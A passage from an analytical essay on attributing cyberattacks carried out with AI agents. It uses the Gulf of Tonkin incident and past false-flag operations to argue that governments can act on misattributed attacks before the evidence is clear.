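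A developer's records help only if the attacker uses that developer's service. The American think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out that Anthropic caught the GTG-1002 campaign only because the hackers were using Anthropic's platform. CNAS added that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether new AI capabilities made a cyberattack possible.

Investigators can use AI too, as Hugging Face did in July, and *AURA* (2025) describes a team of AI agents for attributing cyberattacks. But naming a culprit is harder than sorting logs, and Balassone and colleagues cite research in which language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions. An AI analyst that looks for similarities with known groups might also be easy to fool, because attackers can plant them, as the Olympic hackers did. Kaspersky's analysts avoided that mistake because the match made them suspicious.

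### The Gulf of Tonkin

In August 1964 the accuser, the United States, was mistaken and perhaps deceptive. The U.S. Naval Institute (2008) considers it beyond doubt that North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August. Two days later the Navy reported a second attack, which never happened. President Johnson announced the supposed attack on television that night (HistoryNet), and American aircraft bombed North Vietnamese naval bases on 5 August.

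The commander at sea had warned within hours that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and suggested a full review before any further action. Officials relied on intercepted North Vietnamese messages instead. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the NSA, later wrote that it was hard to imagine the air strikes without this intelligence. His study found that the NSA had used surprisingly few of its intercept reports to support the official version.

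History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok* quotes Hanyok's accusation that NSA officers "deliberately skewed" the evidence given to policymakers. Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, disputed this, and Hanyok defended his findings in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*. Officers may have made an honest mistake on the first night and then chosen evidence to protect it. The intercepts were secret, so an outsider would have found it very hard to tell an honest mistake from deliberate distortion.

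On 7 August Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which let Johnson use military force in Southeast Asia without a declaration of war. Only two senators voted against it. The number of American troops in Vietnam rose from about 23,000 at the end of 1964 to more than 500,000 in 1968. Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971, but American forces kept fighting for another two years. The NSA took about four decades to abandon its claim about the second attack.

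The false report was only one of the causes. The attack on 2 August was real, and officials had drafted a similar resolution that spring, which fits the suspicion that governments use incidents to justify what they already wanted to do. But without the false report, Johnson would have had a much weaker case for air strikes that week.

A government could be just as selective about an AI attack, releasing intercepts that suggest foreign involvement and withholding those that suggest an accident. Forging the agents' logs would be riskier, because a developer or a cloud company might have the originals.

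### How long a false flag needs to last

A false flag would probably not go undetected for years after a major attack on a rich country. Too many companies and governments would investigate, and they would have different evidence. A false flag is more likely to succeed after a minor attack that nobody studies closely, or when the planted evidence implicates a country that officials already distrust.

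But a false flag may need to fool people for only a few days. Congress passed the Tonkin resolution in three days, while public doubts about Olympic Destroyer took five days to appear. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic took effect the same day. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* warns that nuclear-armed rivals could misread an autonomous cyber operation and enter a crisis before anyone could clarify its purpose.

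None of the three cyber deceptions is known to have triggered emergency action against the false suspect. The danger is therefore an inference from how quickly officials can act. The French and South Korean responses show that officials can also choose to wait, though waiting would be harder if AI agents were still spreading from one hospital to the next.

Suppose a ransom gang attacked the nine hospitals using a Chinese open-weight model and an account stolen from a Chinese company. On the first day, both the model and the account would suggest that the attack came from China. On the second day, Commerce could restrict foreign access to American models, citing the risk from Chinese military intelligence. If the FBI traced the gang to another country two weeks later, Commerce would not have to lift the restriction, because the restriction's legal basis would be possible future misuse, not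 this attack.
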